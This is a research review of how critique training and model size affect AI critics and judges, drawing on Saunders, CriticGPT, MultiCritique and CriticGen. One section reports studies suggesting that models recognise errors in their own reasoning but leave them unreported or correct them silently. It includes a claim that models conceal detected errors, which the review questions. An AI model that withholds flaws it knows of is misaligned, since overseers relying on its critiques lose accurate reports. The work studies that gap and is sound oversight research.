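Learning from its own latest outputs mattered most for the smallest judge. Training on a fixed set of earlier outputs instead lowered its score by 23 points, compared with 7 points for the largest. After DPO, the smallest judge often failed to finish its answer and gave a readable verdict in only 43% of cases, which explains why it scored below chance. Long reasoning mattered most for the largest judge. Judges with long reasoning scored 9 points higher than those with short reasoning at 1.5 billion parameters and 26 points higher at 14 billion. Some of this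 difference may come from the starting model, because the judges with short reasoning began from a different version of Qwen2.5.

These interactions make it hard to give a single number for the effect of size. Going from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters added 36 points with the full method, 19 with short reasoning and 53 with DPO. The difference between the best and worst training methods was 25 to 26 points at every size, but the worst method was SFT for the two smaller judges and short reasoning for the largest. Size would therefore look much more important in a study that used only DPO than in one that used only short reasoning.

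Venkatkrishna and colleagues also estimated training costs. At their assumed price for computing time, DPO on the 14-billion-parameter judge cost about $7.09 per training step, including data preparation, or about $5,500 for 781 steps. Over the same number of steps, the full method cost about $6,100 for the 1.5-billion judge ($7.81 per step) and $11,800 for the 7-billion judge ($15.10 per step). The 14-billion judge trained with DPO was therefore less expensive to train than either smaller judge trained with the full method, and at 73.9% it was more accurate than both. These estimates exclude pre-training and the higher cost of running a larger judge.

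The full method's advantage also disappeared on some difficult cases. In one test set, the wrong programs were close to correct, passing 70% to 90% of their tests. The 14-billion-parameter judge scored 67.6% on this set with DPO and 66.8% with the full method. Size still mattered, since the smaller judges trained with the full method scored only 53.1% and 40.7%.

The study has limits as evidence about critics. The judges pick a program and do not have to explain usefully what is wrong with the others. The study also compares training methods with each other, not trained judges with untrained ones, so it cannot give a compute-equivalent gain. The team ran each method with only one random seed and studied mainly one family of models.

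### Small trained critics for coding agents

*Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares trained critics of 4 and 8 billion parameters with the same models before critic training. The critics advise coding agents, which are models that fix problems in real software projects by running commands over many steps. Every five or ten steps, the critic reads the agent's record so far and writes a critique that points out major errors and a better direction, without writing any code.

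The training examples came from Claude Opus 4.6, a large proprietary model from Anthropic. The team first trained the small critics by SFT to reproduce Opus's critiques. It then gave the 4-billion-parameter critic a round of DPO, in which Opus picked the better and worse of that critic's own critiques, but skipped this step for the 8-billion-parameter critic because of limited computing resources. The score is the share of 500 real software issues that the agent fixed. The table shows the only two agents that the team tested with every critic.

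| Critic | Issues fixed by Qwen3-32B (%) | Issues fixed by Qwen3-Next-80B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 20.0 |
| 4 billion, untrained | 10.2 | 20.2 |
| 4 billion, SFT | 11.4 | 24.2 |
| 4 billion, SFT and DPO | 14.4 | 26.2 |
| 8 billion, untrained | 10.0 | 20.6 |
| 8 billion, SFT | 13.8 | 25.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, prompted | 26.8 | 38.2 |

Without fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter critic was no better than the 4-billion-parameter one. Their scores differed by 0.2 and 0.4 points, or one and two issues out of 500. Supervised fine-tuning added 3.8 and 4.6 points to the larger critic's scores, and 1.2 and 4.0 points to the smaller one's. Doubling the size therefore helped only after training, by 2.4 and 1.0 points.

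The results were similar with four other agents. Averaged over all six agents, SFT improved the 4-billion-parameter critic's score by about 6 points, and using the trained 8-billion critic instead added about 2 more. With DPO added, the 4-billion critic beat the 8-billion critic without DPO for four of the six agents. In this study, the second round of training, DPO, helped about as much as doubling the critic's size.

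The same results show that a compute-equivalent gain can be badly wrong when it is extrapolated from two small critics of similar size. With the Qwen3-Next-80B agent, doubling the size of the untrained critic added 0.4 points, while SFT added 4.6 points to the 8-billion critic. If each doubling kept adding 0.4 points, an untrained critic would need 11.5 doublings to match the trained one, which is about 2,900 times the parameters, or 23 trillion. With the Qwen3-32B agent, the larger untrained critic did slightly worse than the smaller one, so the calculation has no answer. But prompted Opus, which is probably far smaller than 23 trillion parameters, beat the trained 8-billion critic by 13 points with both agents.

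Some of the small critics' gain from training is a gain in following instructions, which a larger prompted model may already have. SFT raised the share of the 8-billion-parameter critic's outputs that followed the required format from 43.4% to 85.8%, and cut the share containing commands with no basis in the agent's work from 19.3% to 0%. Before training, this critic also gave almost the same advice every time. Of the 354 errors it reported, 330 were failures to verify the work, and its usual remedy was to run the tests. An untrained 4-billion-parameter critic lowered the score of one agent, GPT-OSS-120B, from 20.4% to 16.8%.

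Even after training, the best small critic trailed Opus by about 12 points with both agents in the table. An automated check of 132 critiques suggests that this was because the small critics gave less accurate and less specific advice. Opus's advice was both correct and specific in 67% of its critiques, compared with 29% for the small critic after SFT. Another 53% of the small critic's advice pointed in the right direction but was too vague, and 18% was wrong. Opus also supplied the training examples, so SFT alone was unlikely to make the small critics better than Opus.

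When Opus could suggest specific code changes, Qwen3-32B fixed 40.6% of the issues, compared with 26.8% when Opus gave only general guidance. In 23 of the 50 issues that Gandhi and colleagues examined, the agent had copied more than 30% of its final code directly from the critic. With general guidance, this happened once. The 8-billion-parameter critic did slightly worse when it learned from the detailed critiques, at 12.6% against 13.8%. A large model can solve part of the problem itself and include the solution in its critique, which a small critic cannot learn to do reliably from examples. Some of the apparent effect of size on critiquing ability is therefore an effect on the ability to solve the task.

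## Tests of whether models know of flaws they do not report

A critic that fails to mention a flaw may not have recognised it, or may have recognised it and left it out. If the model already has the information, critique training can draw it out, and a small model may be good enough. If the model lacks the information, it needs more knowledge, which usually comes with size, though critique training can also teach a model about mistakes it didn't know. This distinction suggests one explanation for the 30-fold estimate from CriticGPT. If prompted ChatGPT already recognised many of the bugs it failed to report, a modest amount of critique data could improve its critiques as much as a very large increase in compute.

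Researchers cannot directly observe what a model knows, so they ask it for the same information in another form, such as a yes-or-no verdict, and compare the answer with its critiques.

### Three abilities on one scale

Saunders and colleagues compared how well the same model could write answers (generation), judge answers (discrimination) and write critiques. They trained each model on all three tasks together so that anything it learned for one task would be available for the others.

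An answer, a verdict and a critique are hard to compare directly. The team therefore measured how much each ability helps to choose between two answers:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. For the generator's score, the team takes one answer without any selection.
3. For the discriminator's score, it keeps the answer that the discriminator rates as less likely to have a flaw.
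4. For the critic's score, the model writes one critique of each answer. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the team keeps the answer with the less serious problem.
5. Labelers compare the kept answer with an unselected one from the same model. The score is the share of comparisons that the kept answer wins, with a tie counting as half a win.

The generator scores 50% by definition. A perfect selector can reach at most 75%, because an answer picked at random from the two is already the better one half of the time.

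This method has two advantages over measuring accuracy. Larger models write fewer flawed summaries, so their discriminators' accuracy can't be compared across model sizes. A discriminator can also gain accuracy by noticing that a question is hard, without seeing anything wrong with a particular answer, but that doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

Each gap is the difference between two scores. If the discriminator scores above the generator, the model can detect when its own answers are poor. If the critic scores above the generator, people could use the critiques to pick better answers. The gap between the discriminator and the critic matters most here. If the discriminator scores higher, the model can detect a poor answer more often than it can show a person why it is poor.

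In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions twice, and half of its answers are correct. Both answers are correct in 25 pairs, both are wrong in 25, and one is correct in the other 50. The discriminator picks the correct answer in 45 of the 50 mixed pairs, for a total of 70 correct answers out of 100. The critic names the real flaw in the wrong answer in only 20 of the mixed pairs. In the other 30, the person has no valid critique and guesses, choosing correctly in 15, so the critic's total is 60. Each extra correct answer adds half a point to the winning share, so the discriminator scores 60% and the critic 55%, a gap of 5 points. In this example, better critique training could help a great deal without any increase in size.

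### The gap did not clearly close with size

On topic-based summaries, the discriminator scored higher than the critic, and the gap stayed about the same at all five model sizes. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their discriminators improved as well. The team concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not put into critiques.

On the synthetic tasks, the discriminator did better on logic formulas, but the critic did better on addition and reading comprehension. The gap may have shrunk on most of these tasks as models got larger, but it grew on reading comprehension.

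A critic can beat a discriminator because a person checks the critic's work but not the discriminator's. The critic can propose flaws it has little confidence in, and the person will reject those that are wrong. Writing a critique may also help a model work out whether the answer is wrong, much as reasoning in writing helps it solve problems.

The opposite result doesn't prove hidden knowledge either. A discriminator can use clues unrelated to any specific flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that theirs might recognise a labeler's writing style and predict that this person's summaries tend to have problems. They also used human judgment as the reference for summaries, and people had missed many flaws in them.

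Part of the gap came from asking for only one critique. The critic did better when people saw the best of eight critiques, as chosen by the model, and better still when they saw all eight, though it still seemed to fall short of the discriminator. In another test, the largest model had to pick the honest summary from pairs in which the other was deliberately misleading, and it scored its own critiques without human help. Sampling more critiques made its choices more accurate, but their accuracy appeared to level off below that of its direct verdicts.

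Because all five models had learned to criticise by SFT alone, the experiment can't show whether stronger critique training would have closed the gap.

### CriticGPT's discriminators

McAleese and colleagues tried to measure the same gap in code. They trained discriminators on pairs of good and bad programs to predict whether a contractor had inserted a bug, and added a large amount of other code to the training data to maximize accuracy. Small discriminators could hardly tell, and accuracy improved smoothly with size. On this task, larger models seem to have knowledge that small ones lack.

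The discriminators' scores were a poor guide to how well the critics did. Critics caught about 54% of the bugs in the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong. They should have caught very few if the discriminator had captured everything the model could recognise. The team tentatively concluded that training a discriminator is not enough to extract what a model knows, and left measuring the gap to future work.

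The 54% supports the claim that critics can find bugs a discriminator misses, but it does not show that critics are better overall. The team selected the cases where the discriminator made its worst errors, which was bound to make it look bad. Selecting bugs that the critics missed might have favoured the discriminator. A verdict and a critique each reveal only part of what a model can recognise, so even a gap of zero would not mean that critiques contain everything the model knows.

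In another of the team's experiments, the critic's lack of ability seems the more likely problem. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick which of two solutions to a hard competitive programming problem passed its tests, without running any code. Critiques from an early critic the size of GPT-4 did not help them significantly. The researchers had needed to sample ChatGPT many times to get correct solutions to problems this hard, and they suspect that a single critique used too little computation to find the bugs. They did not test whether a critic with much more computation would have done better.

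### Small classifiers that locate mistakes

Several months before CriticGPT, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested whether a small trained model could find mistakes that a large prompted one missed. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions to five kinds of puzzle, all written by PaLM 2 Unicorn, one of Google's largest models at the time. For four of these kinds, people without special expertise marked the first wrong step and agreed almost perfectly. For the fifth, closing a sequence of brackets, a program did most of the marking.

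Models prompted with three worked examples had to name the first wrong step or say that there was none. The best of them, GPT-4, was right only 52.87% of the time overall.

The team then fine-tuned PaLM 2 Otter, a much smaller model than Unicorn, to locate mistakes. For each puzzle, the team trained a classifier on the other four puzzles and tested it on that one. The table shows each model's accuracy in percent. The team reported the comparison between the first two columns. The other two show results for different prompts from the same study.

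| Puzzle | Otter, trained on the other puzzles | Unicorn, one question about the whole solution | Unicorn, best of three prompts | GPT-4, asked about each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 22.33 | 11.67 | 16.33 | 44.33 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 37.67 | 18.00 | 55.67 | 65.33 |
| Logical deduction | 6.00 | 6.67 | 38.00 | 67.67 |
| Arithmetic | 26.00 | 22.00 | 23.67 | 42.67 |
| Closing brackets | 33.57 | 10.98 | 17.91 | 44.33 |

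The small classifier beat Unicorn on four of the five puzzles when Unicorn was asked one question about the whole solution. Against Unicorn's best prompt for each puzzle, the classifier did better on three and much worse on the other two. GPT-4 beat the classifier on all five when asked to check each step, although GPT-4's figure for brackets comes from a smaller sample. On logical deduction, asking about each step raised Unicorn's accuracy from 6.67% to 38%, so with a better prompt Unicorn showed far more ability to find mistakes than the classifier had learned from the other puzzles.

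The comparison can't separate the effects of training from those of size, because it includes neither the small model before training nor the large model after training. The classifiers also output only the position of a mistake, not a description of it.

A second experiment gives better evidence that a model can have the knowledge to avoid a mistake without being able to find it. The team told Unicorn which step was wrong and had it redo the solution from there. Between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers became correct, depending on the puzzle, while between 0% and 11% of its correct answers became wrong. Some of the improvement came from trying again, since redoing a randomly chosen step fixed 5% to 22% of the wrong answers, but the true location helped more on every puzzle. The team estimated that a classifier would need to be right about 60% to 70% of the time for this correction to work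 well, and its own classifiers never got above 38%.

### Verdicts, answers and explanations since 2025

*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measured a related gap, between a model's scores as a generator and its scores as a validator, which checks whether an answer is right. It compared the two sets of scores across all the candidate answers to a question and found large differences. Training the model to rank answers consistently closed 31.8% of the gap on average, and the gain carried over to tasks outside the training data. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) also corrects the generator's scores for how common each answer is. Its method raised the correlation between the two sets of scores by up to 27 points over the strongest earlier method, without making the validator worse. In both studies, training helped a model use what it had learned more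 consistently, with no change in size, but neither study tested whether the model could explain a flaw.

Two studies discussed earlier come closer to that question. Zhao and colleagues found that larger models were better at recognizing the limitations of research papers, while training improved how well models wrote about them. This fits the idea that models gain knowledge from size and learn to express it through training. Lai and colleagues' results for GPT-5 suggest that the gap between judging and explaining can be much smaller in a strong model, though this may be due to its general training as much as its size.

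Prompted critics may also say little because they don't examine the solution closely. According to *DeepCritic*, their comments on each step are often brief and repeat the solution's own reasoning. To create better training examples, *DeepCritic* had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model, criticise each step, criticise its own first critique, and merge the two. The general model thus produced deeper critiques when it had to review its first attempt.

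### Signals inside the model

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. If a probe can predict errors that the model doesn't mention, the model may contain information about them that doesn't appear in its output.

*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) compared two 8-billion-parameter models based on Llama-3.1-8B, one trained to reason at length and the other an ordinary assistant. A probe predicted whether an answer was correct much better from the reasoning model's hidden states than from the assistant's. General training can therefore strengthen a model's internal signal of whether it is right, and not only its ability to express it, without any increase in size.

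Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared probes with models' own assessments of their mathematical solutions. They measured each method's AUROC, the chance that it rates a random wrong solution as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one, where 0.5 is guessing. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the probe reached 0.95, while the model's stated confidence reached only 0.67. Its average stated confidence was 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones.

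The probes' scores showed no steady trend with model size. They were 0.92, 0.95, 0.67, 0.76, 0.96 and 0.98 for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. These scores come from only 100 problems, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score fell to 0.72 on 200 new ones, so much of the variation may be noise.

Yuan and colleagues interpret the probe's result as evidence that models detect their own errors and conceal them. The probe may instead mostly detect hard problems, the shortcut that Saunders and colleagues designed their method to avoid. When the probe chose among 12 solutions to the same problem, the 3-billion-parameter model got 62% right, compared with 56% for a random choice, 75% for a majority vote and 88% for a perfect selector. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe did slightly worse than chance. In a separate check on solutions to the same problem,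 wrong solutions got higher error scores than correct ones in several models, but the difference was small for the 14-billion-parameter model. The probe therefore seems much better at predicting which problems the model will fail than at identifying which solution is flawed, which is what a critic needs to do.

Yuan and colleagues also tried to use the probe's signal to fix the errors, for example by changing the hidden states or asking the model to revise, but none of these methods helped much. They did not train a model on the signal, which would test more directly whether critique training could turn the signal into written critiques.

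### Errors that models correct without mentioning them

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic mistakes, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the reasoning of four models and let them continue. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave the correct final answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though the mistake carried through to the end of their reasoning. They openly corrected it in less than 6% of cases.

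To check whether the models had ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem again, the team hid the question, leaving the models only the faulty reasoning to work from. The pattern persisted, both in this test and on new problems that could not have been in the training data.

Qwen3-4B, the smallest model in the test, openly recovered from the mistake in 42.7% of the GSM8K cases, far more often than the 32-billion-parameter R1 model. The two families differ in more than size, but the result suggests that whether a model reports an error depends more on how it learned to reason than on its size. The team also computed the average difference in hidden states between runs with a silent correction and ordinary runs. Adding this difference to a model's hidden states made it better at identifying mistakes, and subtracting it made it worse. Because the improvement required no further training,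 it is fairly direct evidence that the models had an ability they were not fully using.

The 8-billion-parameter R1 model silently recovered from only about one in nine of its own errors, compared with more than half of the inserted ones. Its reasoning reached a wrong conclusion on 17.5% of the original GSM8K problems, and it then gave the correct answer on 1.9% of all the problems. An inserted error contradicts things the model can easily work out, but its own errors often come from something it gets wrong in the first place, so critique training may have little hidden knowledge of them to draw out.

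## Benchmark comparisons of small open critics with large prompted models

Since 2023, several teams have fine-tuned open models of about 4 to 13 billion parameters on critiques and compared them with much larger commercial models that were only prompted. These comparisons are a common source of the claim that a small trained critic can match a large model. Interpreting them requires knowing the source of the training critiques, the model the critic was fine-tuned from, the model it was compared with and the judge that scored the results. The same large model often fills several of these roles.

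### The first open critics

In *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-7B on human-written critiques. Many came from Stack Exchange and 16 Reddit forums, where a reply to an answer often works as a critique of it. The team filtered these replies by readers' votes, keeping one that called an answer wrong only if it had more votes than the answer. Paid annotators, who could see the correct answer, wrote another 1,317 critiques at a quoted price of $8 each.

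The Shepherd paper compared Shepherd, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and two other fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-7B, Alpaca and SelFee. The test had 300 questions from six public datasets and 52 Reddit questions posted after the training data of both Shepherd and ChatGPT ended. With GPT-4 as the scorer, Shepherd's average win rate was between 53% and 87%, depending on the comparison. Human raters also preferred Shepherd to Alpaca and SelFee, but on average they rated it about equal to ChatGPT.

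The comparison with Alpaca better separates the effect of training from that of size. Alpaca has the same size and base model, but it was trained on 52,000 general instructions instead of critique data, and it tended to praise every answer. Critique data therefore made a clear difference at 7 billion parameters. The comparison with SelFee suggests that data quality matters too. SelFee was trained on 178,000 examples generated by ChatGPT, and its critiques were often too vague to identify an error. It lost even though its training data contained 33 of the 50 test questions from one of the datasets.

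Shepherd's tie with ChatGPT is weaker evidence of its ability to find flaws, because part of the evaluation used a 7-point scale on which any critique with the right verdict scored at least 4. A critique that clearly called a wrong answer wrong could score 5 even if it missed the important errors. GPT-4's ratings were also used to choose the final model from three saved versions of Shepherd, which gave Shepherd a small advantage when GPT-4 later scored it.

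Other teams soon replaced human critics with GPT-4. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected 63,967 instructions and had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one. The pool included several sizes of the same model family so that a critic could not learn to judge an answer by its style alone. GPT-4 then wrote a critique of each answer, suggesting improvements without giving the solution. The team fine-tuned LLaMA2-13B on all 255,864 critiques to make UltraCM. Auto-J, another 13-billion-parameter critic, also learned from GPT-4. It gives both a critique and a score, according to *Self-Judge* (2024).

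*CriticEval* (2024) tested Auto-J and UltraCM, and both were far behind GPT-4. When models scored answers, the correlation between their scores and human scores, where 100 is perfect agreement, was 76.1 for GPT-4, 61.5 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 40.4 for Auto-J and 32.3 for UltraCM. When models compared two answers, GPT-4 scored 56.2, Auto-J 46.2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 36.4. Auto-J, a small trained critic, therefore beat GPT-3.5 Turbo, a mid-range commercial model, at comparing answers but not at scoring them.

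*CriticEval* also included UltraRM, a reward model that outputs only a score, which Cui and colleagues trained from the same LLaMA2-13B base as UltraCM. UltraRM learned from GPT-4's scores and several sets of human preferences. It beat UltraCM on both tests, 48.5 to 32.3 and 53.1 to 36.4. A 13-billion-parameter model can evidently learn to score answers better than UltraCM does. Training on a quarter of a million written critiques was not a good way to teach scoring, though the extra preference data may explain part of UltraRM's lead.

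### Several teachers instead of one

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, suspected that the GPT-4 critiques were themselves a limit, because a student that copies flawed critiques learns the flaws. Their method, MultiCritique, uses four teachers: GPT-4, Claude-1-instant, Qwen-1.5-72B-Chat and InternLM2-20B-Chat. It builds the training data in these steps:

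1. The team collects 10,700 questions and selects three answers to each, one of low, one of medium and one of high quality.
2. GPT-4 describes the task, writes criteria for judging the answers and, except for mathematics and coding questions, writes a reference answer.
3. Each teacher writes a list of flaws. Every entry gives the location, a description, a suggested revision, the criterion it violates and the severity.
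4. GPT-4 sorts all the entries into seven quality categories, drops or corrects the bad ones and merges the rest into one critique.

The team trained the student, an open 7-billion-parameter model called InternLM2-7B, on 32,100 examples with supervised fine-tuning. They also paired better and worse critiques of the same answer, trained a reward model on 19,700 such pairs, and used it to train the critic further with PPO.

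The team then compared the models' scores with human scores, as in *CriticEval*, and had GPT-4 rate the text of the critiques from 1 to 10, with human critiques as a reference. It also tested verdicts on CriticBench, where the reasons given don't affect the score. It measured these with the F1 score, which combines how often a model's detections are correct with how many of the cases it detects. The table includes the same student after training on three older GPT-4 datasets, among them the one used to train Prometheus, another open critic.

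| Model | Correlation with human scores | GPT-4's rating of the critiques (1–10) | Verdicts (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B, no critique training | 38.78 | 3.73 | 24.71 |
| The same, SFT on Prometheus data | 33.00 | 2.54 | 49.76 |
| The same, SFT on Auto-J data | 45.44 | 3.56 | 67.76 |
| The same, SFT on UltraFeedback | 52.95 | 4.42 | 58.67 |
| The same, SFT on MultiCritique | 58.15 | 5.71 | 75.15 |
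| The same, SFT and PPO on MultiCritique | 63.28 | 6.07 | 75.66 |
| Qwen2-7B, prompted | 50.49 | 5.47 | 45.66 |
| Llama3-8B, prompted | 37.20 | 5.04 | 70.71 |
| Qwen2-72B, prompted | 75.44 | 7.83 | 75.86 |
| Llama3-70B, prompted | 73.28 | 7.05 | 76.80 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted | 61.47 | 5.06 | 51.44 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 76.09 | 7.90 | 78.75 |

Lan and colleagues emphasise that their 7-billion-parameter critic approaches GPT-4, but it does so only in its verdicts. Training closed 94% of the gap between the untrained student and GPT-4 Turbo on verdicts, but only 56% of the gap in the quality of written critiques. Both prompted models with about 70 billion parameters wrote considerably better critiques than the trained student, though their verdicts were about as accurate as the student's. From verdicts alone, one would conclude that training a small model makes up for a tenfold difference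 in size.

Training can improve a model's verdicts while making its critiques worse. SFT on the Auto-J data raised the student's verdict score from 24.71 to 67.76, but GPT-4's rating of its critiques fell slightly, from 3.73 to 3.56. With the Prometheus data, the verdict score doubled and the critiques became much worse. A change of format may explain part of that drop. Prometheus takes a reference answer and criteria as input. The benchmarks don't provide these, so Lan and colleagues taught the student to write them itself.

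### Learning the format

Some of the trained critic's gain on verdicts probably comes from learning to answer in the expected way. The untrained InternLM2-7B scored 24.71, while Llama3-8B, a model of similar size that also had no critique training, scored 70.71. The trained critic therefore leads InternLM2-7B by 51 points but Llama3-8B by only 5. A model can get a very low F1 score if it calls nearly every answer correct or if its verdicts are unreadable, and a modest number of examples can fix both problems without teaching it to find more mistakes. Gandhi and colleagues found the same kind of gain in their small critics for coding agents.

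The test conditions also made the format harder for the untrained models. Lan and colleagues gave no model any worked examples, because the fine-tuned critics could not use them. This treated the models equally, but worked examples are the usual way to show a prompted model what kind of answer to give. A stronger baseline would use the best prompt the researchers can find. Tyen and colleagues' tests on locating mistakes showed how much the prompt can matter.

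Lan and colleagues varied the amount of SFT data from 1,000 examples upwards and found that the student's skill at critique improved steadily at first, then levelled off beyond about 12,000. More data did not make up for lower quality, as the student trained on all of UltraFeedback wrote worse critiques than the one trained on MultiCritique, which has an eighth as many examples. Examples covering answers of low, medium and high quality also worked better than examples from a single quality level.

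The early plateau could mean that SFT mostly teaches a model to express what it can already recognise, or that a 7-billion-parameter model had learned all it could from this kind of example. To tell these explanations apart, the team would have had to train a larger model on the same data and see whether its plateau was higher. PPO after SFT raised the rating of the critiques from 5.71 to 6.07, so the plateau is not a hard limit. This gain depended on keeping only the pairs for which four small models produced better revisions from the better critique than from the worse one. Without this filter, PPO lowered the rating to 4.84.

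The choice of teacher made little difference. In a separate experiment, Lan and colleagues trained students on the critiques of one teacher at a time. GPT-4 rated the students' critiques 5.07 when the teacher was GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest, and 4.84 when it was InternLM2-20B, the smallest at 20 billion parameters, with the other two in between. Training on the combined critiques gave 5.17. But GPT-4 had prepared the task descriptions, criteria and reference answers for the examples, so it had some influence on every student.

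### Rivals that age

These studies usually make their headline comparison with the best-known large model of the time, which soon stops being a good measure of what size can do. In 2023, Shepherd tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo, its strongest rival. A year later, Lan and colleagues published a table in which prompted Llama3-8B, a small model without any critique training, had almost the same rating for its critiques as GPT-3.5 Turbo (5.04 against 5.06) and a much better score on verdicts. Its scores for answers agreed less well with human ones.

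Trained critics also improve when they are built on newer base models, so the small models' progress does not by itself show that critique training has become unnecessary. But small and large models have both changed, so an old tie between a small trained critic and a large prompted model may no longer hold. Repeating a 2023 comparison today would require retraining the critic from a current small model and testing it against a current large one.

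Another problem is that Lan and colleagues tested the small critics themselves but took the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo from an earlier publication. On the correlation measure, Auto-J scored 36.1 in their table and 40.4 in *CriticEval*, and UltraCM scored 21.5 and 32.3. The cause may be a different prompt or selection of questions. Since scores for the same critic differed by about 4 and 11 points on nominally the same test, small gaps between models run by different teams are not reliable.

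### CriticGen and the teacher's answer key

The CriticGen study by Du and colleagues is a recent example with much more data and much stronger teachers. Its design is better than most because it includes larger untrained models from the student's own family. One model reads a question and an answer and writes a rubric of about eight criteria for that answer. For each criterion in turn, a second model writes a score from 0 to 5, a reason, a suggestion for revision and a revised answer. The questions come from five datasets of mathematics and general reasoning.

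The table gives results for the second model. The last two columns show how closely the written reasons and suggestions match GPT-5's. The team split each text into short units of meaning and measured their similarity to the units in GPT-5's text, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Qwen2.5 critic | Correlation with reference scores | Match of reasons (F1) | Match of suggestions (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
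| 7 billion, prompted | 0.636 | 0.580 | 0.484 |
| 14 billion, prompted | 0.814 | 0.582 | 0.526 |
| 32 billion, prompted | 0.810 | 0.584 | 0.553 |
| 7 billion, fine-tuned | 0.952 | 0.715 | 0.734 |

Prompted GPT-5 reached a correlation of 0.92. Increasing model size from 7 to 14 billion parameters raised scores a lot, but going to 32 billion raised them no further. Fine-tuning the smallest model helped more than either increase in size. Du and colleagues conclude that the gains come from their training and not from model size alone, which is sound for this test.

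The test itself is the problem, because GPT-5 wrote its rubrics, reference scores and reasons. When the collected answers to a question did not cover the whole range of scores from 0 to 5, GPT-5 also wrote answers of the missing quality and graded them. The test includes only examples that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both gave the same score as GPT-5.

This filter removes many careless scores, but it also limits the test set to examples on which the large models agree, because the team applied it before splitting the data into training and test sets. Suppose an answer contains a subtle flaw that GPT-5 overlooks. If one of the other two models notices it, the scores will probably differ and the filter will remove the example. If all three overlook it, the example stays, with a score that treats the answer as sound. A student that found the flaw would lose marks for improving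 on its teachers.

A fine-tuned critic can appear to beat the model that taught it partly because GPT-5 does not always repeat the scores it gave when it wrote the references. The critic learned from more than a million examples to predict the score three large models would agree on, and its answers may be more consistent than a single new answer from GPT-5. That is useful to anyone who wants an inexpensive substitute for the three models.

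The match between the Qwen2.5 models' reasons and GPT-5's hardly changed with size, rising from 0.580 at 7 billion parameters to 0.584 at 32 billion. The larger models may explain flaws no better, or they may raise sound objections that differ from GPT-5's. Most of the fine-tuned critic's gain was in coverage, the share of GPT-5's points that it also made, which rose from 0.52 to 0.72. The share of its own points that matched GPT-5's rose only from 0.67 to 0.72. The critic had learned to cover as much ground as its teacher, which could reflect greater skill, a longer and more standard format, or both.

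Du and colleagues also took the test examples from the same collection as the training examples, setting aside about one in 50. Each question has several answers, and each answer has several criteria. If the collection was split by example instead of by question, the same questions would appear in both sets, and a critic could benefit from having seen them in training.

### Tests that depend less on the references

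Du and colleagues ran two tests in which copying GPT-5's wording should matter less, and the trained critic's advantage was much smaller in both. In the first, each critic wrote the revised answer itself, and GPT-5 judged whether it was better under the same criterion. Fine-tuning raised the share of answers that the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 69.5% to 73.2% and lowered the share it made worse from 10.8% to 6.7%. The prompted Qwen2.5-32B made only 4.3% of answers worse, and Ministral-3-14B, a prompted model from Mistral, improved 73.8%. A larger model without critique training could therefore do about as well as the fine-tuned one, although it had agreed with the reference scores much less.

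Writing the critique seemed to help the revision. When the team trained a 4-billion-parameter critic without the reasons, without the suggestions, or on revised answers alone, its success rate fell from 73.5% to between 60% and 62%. This suggests that the training examples taught the critic more than a surface format, at least on questions like those in the training data.

The other test used Feedback Bench, a benchmark from the Prometheus project that the team had not trained on. It gives the critic a question, an answer, a reference answer and a scoring rubric. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter critic reached a correlation of 0.756 with the reference scores, compared with 0.752 for the same model without fine-tuning. This gain of 0.004 was much smaller than the 0.316 that fine-tuning had added on the team's own data.

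Du and colleagues call the improvement modest but consistent, since two other correlation measures also rose slightly. Some of the difference between the two tests may come from the reference answer, which lets an untrained model compare two texts instead of finding the flaw. Even so, a correlation of 0.75 leaves plenty of room for improvement, and fine-tuning on 1.2 million examples barely raised it. The team did not run the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models or GPT-5 on this benchmark, so the result shows that little of the training gain carried over, but not how much a larger model would have helped. Fine-tuned judges have often failed on unfamiliar formats.

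### Human scores as the reference

*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compared models that judge text about images with human scores. LLaVA-Critic-7B is an open model trained specifically for evaluation. Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B is a general model that reasons at length and has about twice as many parameters. Both models, and Google's proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave scores from 1 to 5 with the same prompts.

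On Polaris, a set of 8,726 image captions that several people had rated, LLaVA-Critic's scores correlated at 0.906 with the average human rating, compared with 0.128 for Phi-4's. Kumar and colleagues conclude that specialisation in evaluation matters more than scale.

The experiment does not show that specialisation caused this very large gap, because the two models come from different families and the study did not test LLaVA-Critic's base model without critic training. A correlation as low as 0.128 also suggests a specific failure. On a second benchmark, Phi-4 gave most answers a score of around 4 regardless of their quality. A judge that did the same with captions would have a very low correlation even if its usual score were close to the human average.

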